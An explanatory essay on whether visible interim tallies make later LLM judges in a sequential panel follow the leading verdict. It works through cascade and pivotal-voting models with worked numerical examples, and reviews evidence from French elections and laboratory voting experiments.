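# Do Visible Interim Tallies Make Later LLM Judges Follow the Leading Verdict?

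## What is a sequential panel of LLM judges, and what would count as herding in it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives a piece of work, usually another model's output, along with some criteria, and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work being evaluated, C is whatever comes with it (the question, a marking guide, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Visible tallies cause trouble because they add other judges' verdicts to C.

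Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. Answer A says no, in a single line. Answer B says yes, in a tidy paragraph explaining that 1900 is divisible by 4. A is right, because a century year must also be divisible by 400. A judge can assess these answers in several ways. It can score one answer on its own. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, asks for written reasoning followed by a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge can also read both answers and choose the better one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lets it declare a tie. Or the judge can label an answer "accurate" or "inaccurate", much like marking a social media post "allowed" or "remove".

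Developers use these verdicts to rank models, filter training data and reward a model during training. At run time, a judge can also pick the best of several drafts. LLM judges are appealing mostly because they cost less than human ones. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three LLMs for scoring because 300 patient records, ten models and four scores per diagnosis came to more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for the doctors to do.

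A panel is a group of LLM judges whose verdicts on the same item are combined, usually by majority. One reason to use several judges instead of one is that any single model has quirks, such as a taste for long answers, and models from different companies might have different ones. Another reason is mathematical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces it to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each judge is right more often than not, and the judges err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time; with nine it is about 90%. This argument depends heavily on the judges erring independently, and showing them each other's votes is an obvious way to lose that independence.

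### Five judges and one item

Suppose five judges must choose between the two leap-year answers.

In a blind panel, each judge reads only the question, the two answers and the criteria. The three models in the clinical study worked this way, and the researchers averaged their scores. The order of the judges makes no difference, because no judge sees another's vote. A verdict given this way is a solo verdict. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are misled by the tidy paragraph and choose B, while judges 3, 4 and 5 apply the century rule and choose A. The panel picks A by three votes to two.

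If the same five vote one after another, they are a sequential panel. Each of them can also be shown the running count, which *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) calls the interim tally: the number of votes each option has so far, without the voters' names. With the tally shown, the voting could go like this.

| Judge | Solo verdict | Tally on view | Vote cast |
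|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A 0, B 0 | B |
| 2 | B | A 0, B 1 | B |
| 3 | A | A 0, B 2 | B |
| 4 | A | A 0, B 3 | B |
| 5 | A | A 0, B 4 | A |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism in question. With the same judges and the same item, the panel now picks the wrong answer by four to one. Two of the five verdicts differ from the solo verdicts, a flip rate of 40%. If judges 3, 4 and 5 had gone first, the same pull would have favoured A.

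A third possibility is to show later judges the whole record of who voted for what, and why. Judge 3 would then read that judge 1 chose B "because 1900 divides by four". Unlike a count, this reason is something judge 3 can check, and a judge who knows the century rule may see at once what it leaves out. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction for people, between seeing only what others did and also seeing the evidence they acted on. In its model, however, people see the evidence itself, whereas a judge's written reason is only an account of it, and a fluent account of a mistake may mislead later judges more than a vote count would.

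### Where judges come to see earlier verdicts

Most documented systems that show judges earlier verdicts also show them the reasons. An early example, *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), had LLM referees speak in a set order and pasted what earlier referees had said into the next one's prompt. It decided comparisons by majority vote and averaged the scores. Speaking order was already a concern, so *ChatEval* also included a version in which the referees answer at the same time within each round, to cancel its effect.

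Later designs often begin blind and then open up. In *CollabEval* (2026) three judges first give verdicts separately, each with a confidence score and a justification. They then discuss, and if they still disagree, a final judge reads the whole file and decides. The majority-voting module in Swarms, a software toolkit for running groups of models, does something similar if the user asks for more than one round. By default there is one round and the voters see only the task. From the second round on, each voter also reads its peers' answers, labelled by name, and the earlier consensus. (A further model writes that consensus, so despite the module's name nobody need count anything.)

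In some other systems, the models that vote also write the answers being voted on. MassGen, for example, is an open-source tool in which several models work on a task, share their answers and vote once they think one is good enough. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a system of this type, with the tally hidden in one condition and visible in the other. The "visible tally" is a full voting record, showing which agent voted for which answer and the reasons given. The system also differs from a panel of judges because an agent may vote for its own answer.

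A judge can see earlier verdicts even when no one has designed a panel. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, list several ways this can happen: a score attached to a revised draft, a label from an earlier stage of a pipeline, or a model's own rating from the previous round. The prompts they tested include two short lines giving an attempt number and a prior score. This resembles an interim tally with one vote, although the score supposedly belongs to an earlier draft, and a later draft may deserve a different one.

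In a sequential panel, the judges vote on the same item, one after another. You et al. use "sequential" more broadly, for any design in which later stages depend on the output of earlier ones, as when one model extracts the medical terms from a report and another scores the report using them. An early error can spoil every later stage, but this design is not a sequential panel because the extractor doesn't vote.

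Bare running counts are harder to find. The nearest case among voting systems is DAO-AI, an LLM agent that Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues built to vote on proposals in blockchain organisations, where members vote with tokens and anyone can watch the totals (*DAO-AI*, 2025). They ran it on past proposals, with instructions that refer to the leading tally and tell the model to use vote progress "only as a data point" while choosing independently. But the agent also reads forum opinion and market data, and it is a single LLM voter among human votes, not part of a panel of models. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes a plainer count on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which shows public upvote counts alongside feeds of trending posts. However, an upvote is a weak verdict, because agents are not asked whether a post is correct and can skip it without voting.

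### Herding, and the things that look like it

Herding means that later judges move toward the leading option because they can see that it leads, as judges 3 and 4 in the table did. Other writers use the word differently. Bikhchandani and colleagues call any run in which everyone acts alike from some point on a herd, and they note that "herding" has several meanings even within their own field. Kohli applies the term to judges who make the same mistakes without ever seeing each other's votes, which is not herding under the causal definition used here.

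A cascade, the extreme case of herding, is a run of votes in which each voter follows the earlier votes regardless of its own evidence. For an LLM judge, that evidence has to be its own reading of the item. If judge 4 would have voted B however strongly its own reading favoured A, it is in a cascade, and its vote gives judge 5 no information about the answers. Herding can be much milder. A judge that leans slightly toward A might give way to a count of 0 to 2, while a confident one holds out, as judge 5 did.

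Neither word settles whether the judge was wrong to move, because other judges' votes are often good evidence. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time, errors are independent, and both answers start out equally likely to be the better one. Judge 3's own reading favours A, and it learns that two judges voted blind for B. Each vote for B multiplies the odds on B by 7/3, and judge 3's own reading multiplies them by 3/7. The resulting odds are 7 to 3 in favour of B, so judge 3 should switch. This is sound learning, which means moving toward the leader only as far as the earlier votes are real evidence that it is right. It can still lead to the wrong answer, as it would here, because each vote has a 30% chance of being wrong.

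The calculation changes if judge 2 copied judge 1. The two votes then provide only as much evidence as one, so the odds return to even and judge 3 has no reason to prefer B. The tally is "2" in both cases, so a judge needs some idea of how the votes came about to draw a sound conclusion from it.

Deference is adopting others' verdict because the prompt or the model's training favours agreement, regardless of how strong that verdict is as evidence. The most obvious source would be an instruction to reach consensus, which Chan and colleagues left out of ChatEval. Training is less visible as a source. *Let There Be Claws* raises the possibility that models learn deference to popular accounts from the human text in their training data. Deference and sound learning would look identical in the table, because in both cases judge 3 sees two votes for B and votes B. Both count as herding as defined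 above, but they differ in why the judge moved towards B and how far it should have moved.

### Why agreement settles nothing

A unanimous vote by the five judges may be neither strong confirmation of their verdict nor, if they voted in sequence, a result of herding.

The judges may agree just because the item is easy. Five independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will all be right about 77% of the time. Or the judges may share a mistake. Plenty of text gives the leap-year rule only as "every four years," and five models that learned this version would all choose B even without seeing each other's verdicts. Such overlap is a practical concern, since Kohli found that judges from seven model families tended to fail on the same items. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same concern for panels that check facts without a reference answer, where every judge may accept the same false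 claim.

The order of the votes doesn't establish herding. Herding can produce the sequence B, B, B, B, B, but so can five judges who never see the tally, if B is obviously better or they all make the same mistake. Distinguishing these cases requires running each judge on the item without the tally, then with it, and checking whether its verdict moves toward the leading one.

Even then, one comparison isn't enough, because LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. Feng and colleagues test for this by showing a judge the same two answers twice, in swapped order, and counting how often its preferences don't match. An inconsistent judge will flip some verdicts whatever the tally shows, so herding is only the movement toward the leading verdict beyond what that inconsistency would produce.

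### Two predictions from elections

Part of the reason to expect any such movement comes from elections with a public running count. Yaish and colleagues model one with two options and three equal blocs of voters. Two of the blocs each have a favourite, and their members pay a cost to vote and choose whether and when to do so. Voters in the third bloc have no favourite, vote at times they don't control, and back whichever option is ahead, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

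One prediction for a sequential panel is that a judge who votes late and sees the interim tally will choose the leading option more often than it would when judging alone. This prediction comes from a model in which Yaish and colleagues assume, based on earlier studies of elections and online polls, that late voters follow the leader.

The other prediction is that early voters vote so as to sway late ones. This one does follow from the model, at least when the undecided voters arrive late, because a committed voter gains by adding a vote to the tally before the undecided voters see it. But a committed voter also has a reason to wait, since the later tally shows whether the vote is needed and may save the trouble of casting it. Once B has three votes out of five, no remaining vote is pivotal (able to change the outcome), so a person for whom voting takes effort may as well abstain.

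This second prediction is harder to apply to LLM judges because it requires a voter that wants a particular option to win, expects others to be watching, and has some freedom over when to vote. ChatEval's fixed speaking order, for example, doesn't give judges that freedom. Researchers could still use such a panel to test the narrower question of whether an early judge behaves differently when its prompt mentions that later judges will read its verdict. Told this, Judge 1 might vote B despite leaning only slightly toward it, and leave its doubts out of its written reasons.

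## What do models of sequential voting predict when the tally is public?

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of people who choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence about which choice is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not their evidence. The models explained how a crowd of sensible people can settle on a bad choice. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple version in which two options are equally likely to be the better one. Everyone wants to choose correctly, and each person's private evidence is independent and points to the better option with the same probability for everyone.

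In this version a vote for A cancels a vote for B, so only the size of the lead matters. Once one option leads by two, the next voter should choose it even if their own evidence points the other way. Judge 3 in the leap-year panel was in this position, with odds of 7 to 3 on B after two blind votes for it. Voter 3 would choose B whatever their own evidence, so later voters learn nothing from that vote. Voter 4 therefore learns no more from three votes for B than voter 3 did from two, and also chooses B, as does every later voter.

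### Seven voters and a lead of two

In one example, seven voters are each right 70% of the time when they rely on their own evidence. They do so unless one side leads by at least two votes, in which case they vote with that side.

Starting from a tie, the next two voters are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, and either way a herd begins. The other 42% of the time they split, and the next two voters start again from a tie. Three rounds take six voters. If the votes are still tied after that, which happens 7% of the time, the seventh voter decides the majority. The chance that the majority is right is 0.49 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42²) + 0.42³ × 0.7, or about 83%.

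| Outcome | Blind vote | Tally on view |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| Unanimous and right | 8.2% | 49% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 0.02% | 9% |

Herding lowers this group's accuracy by four percentage points, to about that of five blind voters. It lowers the reliability of a unanimous vote much more. A unanimous vote is right 99.7% of the time when the seven voters are blind, but 84.5% of the time when they see a tally. Unanimous votes are also far more common with a tally, and on average only about three of the seven votes reveal anything about the voter's own evidence.

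Adding voters doesn't help much when the tally is public. The herding group's accuracy levels off at 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, while a blind majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, because individual errors cancel out. A thousand voters with a tally are therefore less accurate than seven without one.

No voter in this example reasons badly. Voter 7 would be right 70% of the time alone and 83% of the time with the tally, so the tally looks like an improvement if we measure only each voter's accuracy. The loss appears when the group combines the votes, because they repeat each other.

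The size of the loss depends on how people vote when the evidence balances exactly, as it does for voter 2 when voter 1's choice conflicts with voter 2's private evidence. In the calculation above, voter 2 follows the private evidence. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a voter facing a tie tosses a coin, which makes the early votes noisier and lowers the herding group's long-run accuracy to about 75%.

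A long herd is also easy to break. Even if a hundred people have chosen B, their votes contain no more evidence than the lead of two that started the run. If someone then publishes one independent piece of evidence for A, as strong as any single voter's, the next voter with private evidence for A faces even odds and may end the herd by choosing A.

All of this assumes that voters know how accurate the others are, which a bare count in an LLM judge's prompt doesn't reveal.

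### Why a voter might ignore the tally

In the 1992 models, people choose for themselves, and a bad choice hurts only the person who makes it. A panel member who wants the panel's single verdict to be right faces a different problem, because one vote usually doesn't change that verdict.

*Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) works out what follows from this. Suppose again that voter 3 sees a 0–2 tally and has private evidence for A, with four voters still to come. Voter 3's vote is pivotal only if the other six split three to three, which requires three of the next four to choose A. If those four vote on their own evidence, the other six voters' evidence is evenly split whenever voter 3 is pivotal. Voter 3's own evidence then tips the balance, and A is right 70% of the time.

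The two early votes for B were real evidence, and voter 3 should still think B is probably the better answer. But voter 3 can vote A without doing harm, since B wins anyway unless later voters find enough evidence to cancel its lead.

Dekel and Piccione's theorem says that if a blind vote has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same rule, and that rule responds to private evidence, then the same rule is also an equilibrium of the sequential vote, whatever the order. In an equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only their own strategy, so it is rational for voters in this one to act as if they couldn't see the tally.

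Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, put the argument into a formula. If a correct verdict is worth v, the gain from voting A is

Pr(pivotal | tally, own evidence) × v × [Pr(A is right | pivotal, own evidence) − ½].

The voter should choose A if the gain is positive and B if it is negative. The tally affects the gain only through the probability that the vote is pivotal. In the example, voter 3 is pivotal 18% of the time at 0–2 and 26% of the time at 1–1, while the bracket is 0.2 in both cases. The tally therefore changes the size of the gain but not which way the voter should vote.

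This directly challenged the cascade account of elections. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch had pointed to US presidential primaries, where certain states coordinated their dates to avoid the consequences of voting in sequence. Dekel and Piccione doubted that cascades were the real issue there. They also showed that an apparent cascade can mislead an observer. In some of their equilibria, early voters use their evidence and later voters vote the same way regardless of theirs, yet the outcome is equivalent to a blind vote's.

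The theorem assumes interchangeable voters. If voter 1 is right 90% of the time and voter 2 only 60%, it matters which of them chose B, so a later voter can learn something from the record that being pivotal doesn't already imply. A panel built from different models is likely to have this problem. The result also generally fails with more than two options, as when judges can declare a tie. When a verdict must be unanimous, Dekel and Piccione don't need the voters to be alike, because a voter's choice matters only if everyone else votes yes, and the voter would therefore have assumed any earlier yes votes anyway.

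### Herding among voters who look ahead

A weakness of the pivotal argument is that voter 3 can safely ignore the tally only if voters 4 to 7 will ignore it too. Mark Fey and Jörgen Wit, in separate work that Dekel and Piccione describe, found that the same game has a second equilibrium. In it, as in the seven-voter example, everyone votes on private evidence until one side leads by two, and then everyone votes with that side.

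Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, proved that this kind of herding is an equilibrium in a much wider class of situations, including votes under any majority threshold. Each voter picks the option that looks better given the tally and their own evidence, just as a person choosing alone would, which Ali and Kartik call sincere behaviour. To prove the result, they had to show that no voter gains by voting any other way.

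Suppose voter 1 chose B and voter 2 also has evidence for B. Voter 2 can't gain by voting for A to keep the group learning. A second vote for B starts a herd, so later votes no longer reveal what those voters know. A vote for A would restore the tie and let later voters reveal their evidence, but the result would change only if they then built a lead of two for A. Even then, their evidence for A would only balance the two pieces for B that voters 1 and 2 already have, so voter 2 wouldn't regret having voted for B.

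Battaglini and colleagues credit Fey and Wit with an objection to this equilibrium. Once a herd is under way, later voters will ignore a dissenting vote, so a voter with contrary evidence does equally well by dissenting or following. Fey and Wit argued that the beliefs sustaining such a herd are unreasonable. It does seem odd for later voters to ignore a dissent that the theory says should never have happened, when the dissenter might have known something. Ali and Kartik's setting partly answers the objection, because following becomes strictly better than dissenting if voters care even slightly about having personally voted for the right option. Their theorem still doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which everyone ignores the tally.

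Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a real group would play, but the herding equilibrium requires simpler reasoning. Its voters only have to judge which option looks better given everything they can see, whereas Dekel and Piccione's voters must reason about the cases in which their vote matters. LLM judges are typically told to pick the better answer, not to vote in whatever way makes the panel's verdict most accurate. A judge that followed this instruction literally and treated the tally as evidence would behave like Ali and Kartik's voters.

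Ali and Kartik also found that when one kind of mistake is more common than the other, as their general model allows, the evidence can favor an option that only a minority has chosen, and a herd can form on it. Suppose reviewers checking programs for bugs flag 40% of the buggy programs but only 5% of the sound ones, and half of all programs have a bug. The first two reviewers of a program find nothing and the third reports a bug. A fourth reviewer who finds nothing should still put the odds of a bug at about 2 to 1, because a report is strong evidence of a bug and finding nothing is only weak evidence against one. A judge who followed the majority here would be deferring to the count without considering how much evidence each vote provides.

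Early votes can have this influence even if they don't count toward the result. In Ali and Kartik's model, a straw vote can start a herd just as a binding vote can, because later voters learn from both.

### Voters who like to back the winner

A voter may also follow the tally because they enjoy being on the winning side. *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (Callander, 2007) models voters who want the better candidate to win and also want to have voted for the winner. It has an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start eventually. The bandwagon can start later than the first one or two favourable votes, which trigger it in the simplest cascade models, so the number of voters who reveal their own evidence varies.

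In *Sequential Voting with Externalities*, Alon, Babaioff and colleagues (2012) modeled votes that express taste, such as "likes" on a post, where no option is objectively correct and voters have no evidence to weigh. Voting ends when one side leads by some number M. They proved that voters start to herd at a small lead whose size doesn't depend on M, so a larger M doesn't make the result depend on more people's tastes.

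An example shows why. Suppose a voter gets 1 for backing their favourite when it wins, 0.5 for backing the other option when that wins, and 0.2 for backing their favourite when it loses. Voters are evenly split between A and B, and M is 10. When B is ahead by nine, a voter who prefers A can end the contest by voting B and get 0.5. Voting A cuts the lead to eight. If later voters follow their tastes, A then has a one in ten chance of winning, so voting A has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the voter chooses B. A lead of nine is therefore already decisive, so a voter who sees a lead of eight faces a similar choice, and the same reasoning applies at each smaller lead down to two. When B leads by one, a vote for A restores the tie and has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5. Herding starts at a lead of two, and it would start there even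 if M were 1,000.

These voters follow the leading option without learning anything from its lead, so the seven-voter calculation, which assumes sound learning, doesn't apply. Whether language models have any similar preference for being on the winning side is a separate question, but a prompt that rewards agreement with the final verdict would create a similar incentive.

In both models, a public tally sometimes does better than blind voting. Callander found that blind voting does better in close races, while sequential voting does better in lopsided ones because bandwagons occur. Alon and colleagues constructed cases in which every blind equilibrium does worse than a herd that follows the first voter. In those cases most people are likely to prefer B from the start, and the best blind equilibrium is for everyone to vote B because it is the safer choice. With a public tally, at least the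 first voter votes honestly, so one person's preference affects the result.

### What a small cost changes

Dekel and Piccione's theorem still holds when voters can abstain, provided that voting is free. Battaglini (2005), in *Sequential Voting with Abstention*, showed that the theorem fails when voting has even an arbitrarily small cost, because the blind and sequential votes then generally have no equilibria in common.

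When voting has a cost c, a voter compares the gain from the formula above with c, so the size of the gain matters as well as its sign. If v is 1 and all the others still vote on their own evidence, voter 3's gain is about 0.053 at a tally of 1–1 and 0.035 at 0–2. At a cost of 0.04, voter 3 therefore votes at 1–1 and abstains at 0–2. In a blind election, voter 3 couldn't base this decision on the tally.

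A public tally can therefore change who votes even if it never changes anyone's mind. In this example, voters who favour the leading side have more reason to abstain. At 0–2, a voter whose evidence favours B gains only about 0.02 by voting, because the vote matters only if A catches up, and the voter's evidence makes that less likely. Battaglini also found that if the organiser picks a suitable threshold for victory and the cost of voting is small, the blind vote's only symmetric equilibrium is better than every equilibrium of the sequential vote. In the laboratory elections that Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey ran, the sequential vote did better on average, though later voters gained at the expense of earlier ones.

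### Gains from choosing when to vote

The models discussed so far fix the order of voting. If voters can choose when to vote, a public tally can become an advantage, because the timing of a vote also carries information.

*Voting with Endogenous Timing* (Schmieter, 2022) models voters who all want the correct verdict, but some have stronger evidence than others. They can vote in either of two periods, and those who wait see the count from the first. In the best equilibria, people with strong evidence vote early and people with weak evidence wait. For example, if one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time when all three vote on their own evidence without seeing a tally. If the strong voter goes first and the others follow, the majority is right 90% of the time. The others follow because they can infer that an early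 vote comes from someone with good evidence.

Schmieter proved that the best equilibria of this game beat every equilibrium of a blind vote or a fixed-order vote. In these equilibria, late voters herd, moving toward the leading option because it leads, and the group does better as a result. In a fixed order, a strong voter may come last, and a bare count doesn't show which early votes deserve attention. Confidence scores like those CollabEval's judges give could supply some of that information if they were reliable.

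González-Díaz, Herold and Domínguez (2016), in *Strategic Sequential Voting*, found another benefit when there are three candidates. If 40 of 100 voters support C and the other 60 dislike C but are evenly divided between A and B, C wins a blind vote with 40 votes to 30 each for A and B. In their two-period game, people with one strong favourite vote early to show that their candidate is a serious contender. People who mainly want to stop someone wait to see which rival has the better chance. If A is ahead of B after the first period, C's remaining opponents can vote for A.

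In a three-way race, however, an early vote can backfire. In *The Strategic Dis/advantage of Voting Early*, Dekel and Piccione point out that early votes narrow the field, which may drive later voters toward an opponent of the early voter's favourite. Voters in their model choose when to vote before they know their own preferences, just as American states set primary dates before the candidates are known. In González-Díaz and colleagues' model, voters already know whom they support.

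### A two-turn game with an undecided voter

The model by Yaish, Abramova and Böhme has three blocs of equal weight, so each can be treated as a single voter. One supports A, one supports B, and the third is undecided and votes for whichever is ahead, or tosses a coin if neither is.

The game has two turns. Votes within a turn are simultaneous, and everyone sees the tally between turns. Each supporter can vote in turn 1 or wait, and those who wait can vote or abstain in turn 2. A supporter gets 1 if their option wins and −1 if it loses. A coin toss settles a tie, so a tie is worth 0 on average. Voting reduces a voter's payoff by c, which is less than 1. The undecided voter votes in turn 1 with probability q1 and in turn 2 with probability q2, and otherwise doesn't vote.

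Yaish and colleagues assume that the undecided voter follows the leader, rather than deriving this from evidence, as the cascade theorists do, or from a wish to be on the winning side. Their model also has no correct answer for the undecided voter to learn about. It derives only when the two supporters vote, given that the undecided voter will follow the leader, so it can't independently support the claim that late voters herd.

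The game is easiest to solve from the end, starting with an A supporter who waited. Tallies here list A's votes first.

At 0–2 the election is already decided, so you abstain. At 1–1 both of the others have voted and your vote would decide the election. Winning is worth more to you than the cost of voting, so you vote. At 1–0 the vote for A must have come from the undecided voter, and you may be able to avoid the cost because A could win without your vote. You vote only if the B supporter is likely enough to respond with a vote for B.

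A 0–0 tally means the undecided voter didn't come early, so the chance that they come late is q2 / (1 − q1). Your vote is worth 1 to you if they stay away, but their coin toss halves that value if they come. Voting is therefore worthwhile for you if c is below 1 − q2 / (2(1 − q1)).

A 0–1 tally is the hardest to interpret because you can't tell who cast the vote. If it was the undecided voter, your rival hasn't voted yet and may think the race is safe. If it was your rival, the undecided voter may still add a second vote for B. The threshold depends on how likely each case is, and so on how often supporters vote early.

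### When the undecided voter comes late

The game becomes simple if the undecided voter never arrives in turn 1 (q1 = 0), because a single early vote for B must then be your rival's. Suppose q2 = 0.4 and c = 0.1. Replying costs 0.1 and produces a tie unless the undecided voter arrives in turn 2, so you reply whenever c is below 1 − q2 = 0.6. You also vote at 0–0, where the threshold is 0.8.

Suppose your rival votes early. If you also vote early, the tally is 1–1, the undecided voter has no leader to follow, and you get 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. If you wait until turn 2 to vote, the undecided voter joins your rival with probability 0.4, in which case you lose. Otherwise you tie, so your expected payoff is −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5.

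Suppose your rival waits. If you vote early, your rival votes in response, but with probability 0.4 the undecided voter joins you and you win, so your expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If you also wait, you both vote in turn 2 and the undecided voter tosses a coin, so your expected payoff is −0.1.

| Your choice | Rival votes early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vote early | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.1 |

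Voting early is better by 0.4 in both columns, which is exactly q2, the chance that there will be someone to sway. (Yaish and colleagues' statement of this case describes the supporters as indifferent about voting early, but their own formula for the difference gives q2, so at these costs that could be true only if q2 were zero.)

Both supporters therefore vote early, and each ends up with −0.1, the same as if both had waited. Each wants to create a lead, but their votes tie, so the undecided voter, who would have followed a leader, never sees one. An observer of this election would find no herding, even though the possibility of herding determined when everyone voted.

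### Last-minute voting

The incentive reverses, favoring waiting, when the undecided voter usually comes early and voting is expensive. Voters can't see other votes cast in the same turn, so an early vote can't sway someone who votes then. A voter who waits can see whether a vote is still worth paying for.

If q1 = 0.8, q2 = 0, c = 0.5 and your rival waits, voting early gives you an expected payoff of −0.4. The undecided voter picks your side 40% of the time, and you win, for a payoff of 0.5. Another 40% of the time they pick the other side, and your rival breaks the 1–1 tie against you, for a payoff of −1.5. The remaining 20% of the time they don't vote, your rival replies half the time, and your payoff averages 0. A similar calculation gives −0.3 for waiting, so you and your rival both wait.

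Each supporter must then guess what the other will do. The leading supporter wants to vote only if the trailing one will vote, and the trailing one wants to vote only if the leading one will abstain. In equilibrium, the trailing supporter votes with probability c, the cost of voting, and the leading supporter votes with probability 1 − c. A higher cost makes the trailing supporter more likely to vote because the leading supporter is more inclined to abstain, which gives the trailing supporter's vote a better chance of forcing a tie.

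Yaish and colleagues also proved that equilibria exist in which supporters sometimes vote early and sometimes late. Equilibria in which supporters vote only at the last minute require a rather high cost of voting. On a scale where turning a tie into a win is worth 1, the threshold cost in their numerical work averaged 0.57 when supporters would still vote at a tally of 0–0 and 0.76 when they would abstain.

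If voting is free, waiting never does better than voting early. A supporter's choice of option is fixed, so the interim tally can only help them decide whether to vote, and that help has no value when voting is free. The model therefore gives no reason for an LLM judge with no voting cost to wait until the last minute.

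## Do people follow a public tally?

The studies that Yaish and colleagues cite to support their assumption about late voters mostly compare vote totals. A public tally can raise the leading option's share in four ways.

Suppose A has 49% of the votes counted so far, B has 26% and C has 13%, and you had planned to vote for C. You might switch to A because you like being on the winning side, or because you take its lead as evidence that it is better than you thought. You might decide that C is hopeless and vote for whichever of A and B you dislike less. Or you might not vote at all. If supporters of B and C stay home more often than supporters of A, A's share rises even if nobody changes their mind.

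Herding here means only backing the winner or learning from others. It excludes deserting a hopeless candidate, which can just as easily help the runner-up, and staying at home, which gives no candidate a vote. An LLM judge that must return a verdict can't stay at home, so a human result that comes mostly from turnout may not apply to LLM judges.

### Staying at home

Until 2005, French citizens in Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana and French Polynesia often voted for president after learning who had won. Mainland France, with about 96% of the population, stopped voting at 8 p.m. Paris time, when it was still early afternoon in the Caribbean. Television channels immediately announced estimates that were usually within a point of the final result. A reform then moved voting in these territories to Saturday, a day before the mainland votes.

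Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared turnout before and after the reform. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the western territories, but only from 55% to 64% in the eastern ones, which had always voted before the result came out. They estimate that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, with figures from 6 to 18 across their statistical models.

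As a check, they ran the same comparison on parliamentary elections, where the mainland result doesn't determine who will represent a territory. The estimated effect was 4 points, with a standard error of 5 points. That isn't distinguishable from zero, but it isn't clearly distinguishable from 11 points either, so the check is only mildly reassuring.

This design isolates the effect on turnout fairly well, but the voters had learned a practically final result, and a partial count gives people less reason to stay at home. In the 2017 presidential runoff, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while the French were still voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that this lowered turnout by 3 to 4 percentage points. A later version of the analysis, which adds the 2022 election as a comparison, puts the drop at 1.1 points. It also finds tentative signs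 that the news slightly helped the losing candidate.

In a laboratory, researchers can set the cost of voting and see each voter's evidence. In *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2007), students voted in groups of three on which of two jars a computer had picked. Each student privately drew one ball, whose colour indicated the right jar three times in four. Each member earned 50 cents if the group chose correctly and 10 cents if it didn't, and voting cost either 2 or 8 cents. Some groups voted all at once, while in others the students voted in turn and could see the earlier votes.

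The 2005 version of the study gives the abstention rates in detail.

| Voter's position and what they saw | Abstained, 2-cent vote | Abstained, 8-cent vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three voting at once | 39% | 68% |
| First voter | 34% | 47% |
| Second voter, first vote matches own ball | 72% | 87% |
| Second voter, first vote contradicts own ball | 41% | 69% |
| Third voter, first two votes split | 29% | 44% |
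| Third voter, first two votes agree | 100% | 93% |

People used the tally to decide whether a vote was worth paying for. Third voters who could no longer affect the result abstained 270 times out of 283. Second voters whose evidence agreed with the first vote abstained much more often than those whose evidence contradicted it, as the theory predicts.

Visible votes may have made the groups slightly more accurate. Battaglini and colleagues counted how often a group made the choice that all three balls together supported, treating a tie as half a success. At the low voting cost, groups voting in turn scored 85% and groups voting at once scored 80%. At the high cost, the scores were 77% and 73%. Neither gap is statistically significant on its own. The first voters paid for much of this accuracy. At the high cost, about half of them voted, although in theory they should all have left the voting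 to others.

### Switching to the leader

Voters in these laboratory elections voted against their own ball in only 27 of 1,860 sequential decisions. The first vote contradicted the second voter's ball about 140 times, and the second voter followed the first vote in only one of those cases.

This is weaker evidence against herding than it looks, because nobody in the experiment had both a good reason to follow the tally and a vote that could change the outcome. As in the cascade models, one contrary vote only balances a voter's own evidence, so second voters had no reason to switch. Two contrary votes did give third voters a reason to switch, but by then the group had already decided and voting only cost them money.

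In the experiment, a third voter could pay 2 cents to join two others on the winning side, but almost all third voters kept the money. Battaglini and colleagues contrast this with work by Hung and Plott (2001), who paid people to vote with the majority and found that they conformed. People will back a winner for a reward, but students choosing between jars don't seem to find it rewarding in itself, though people choosing a president might.

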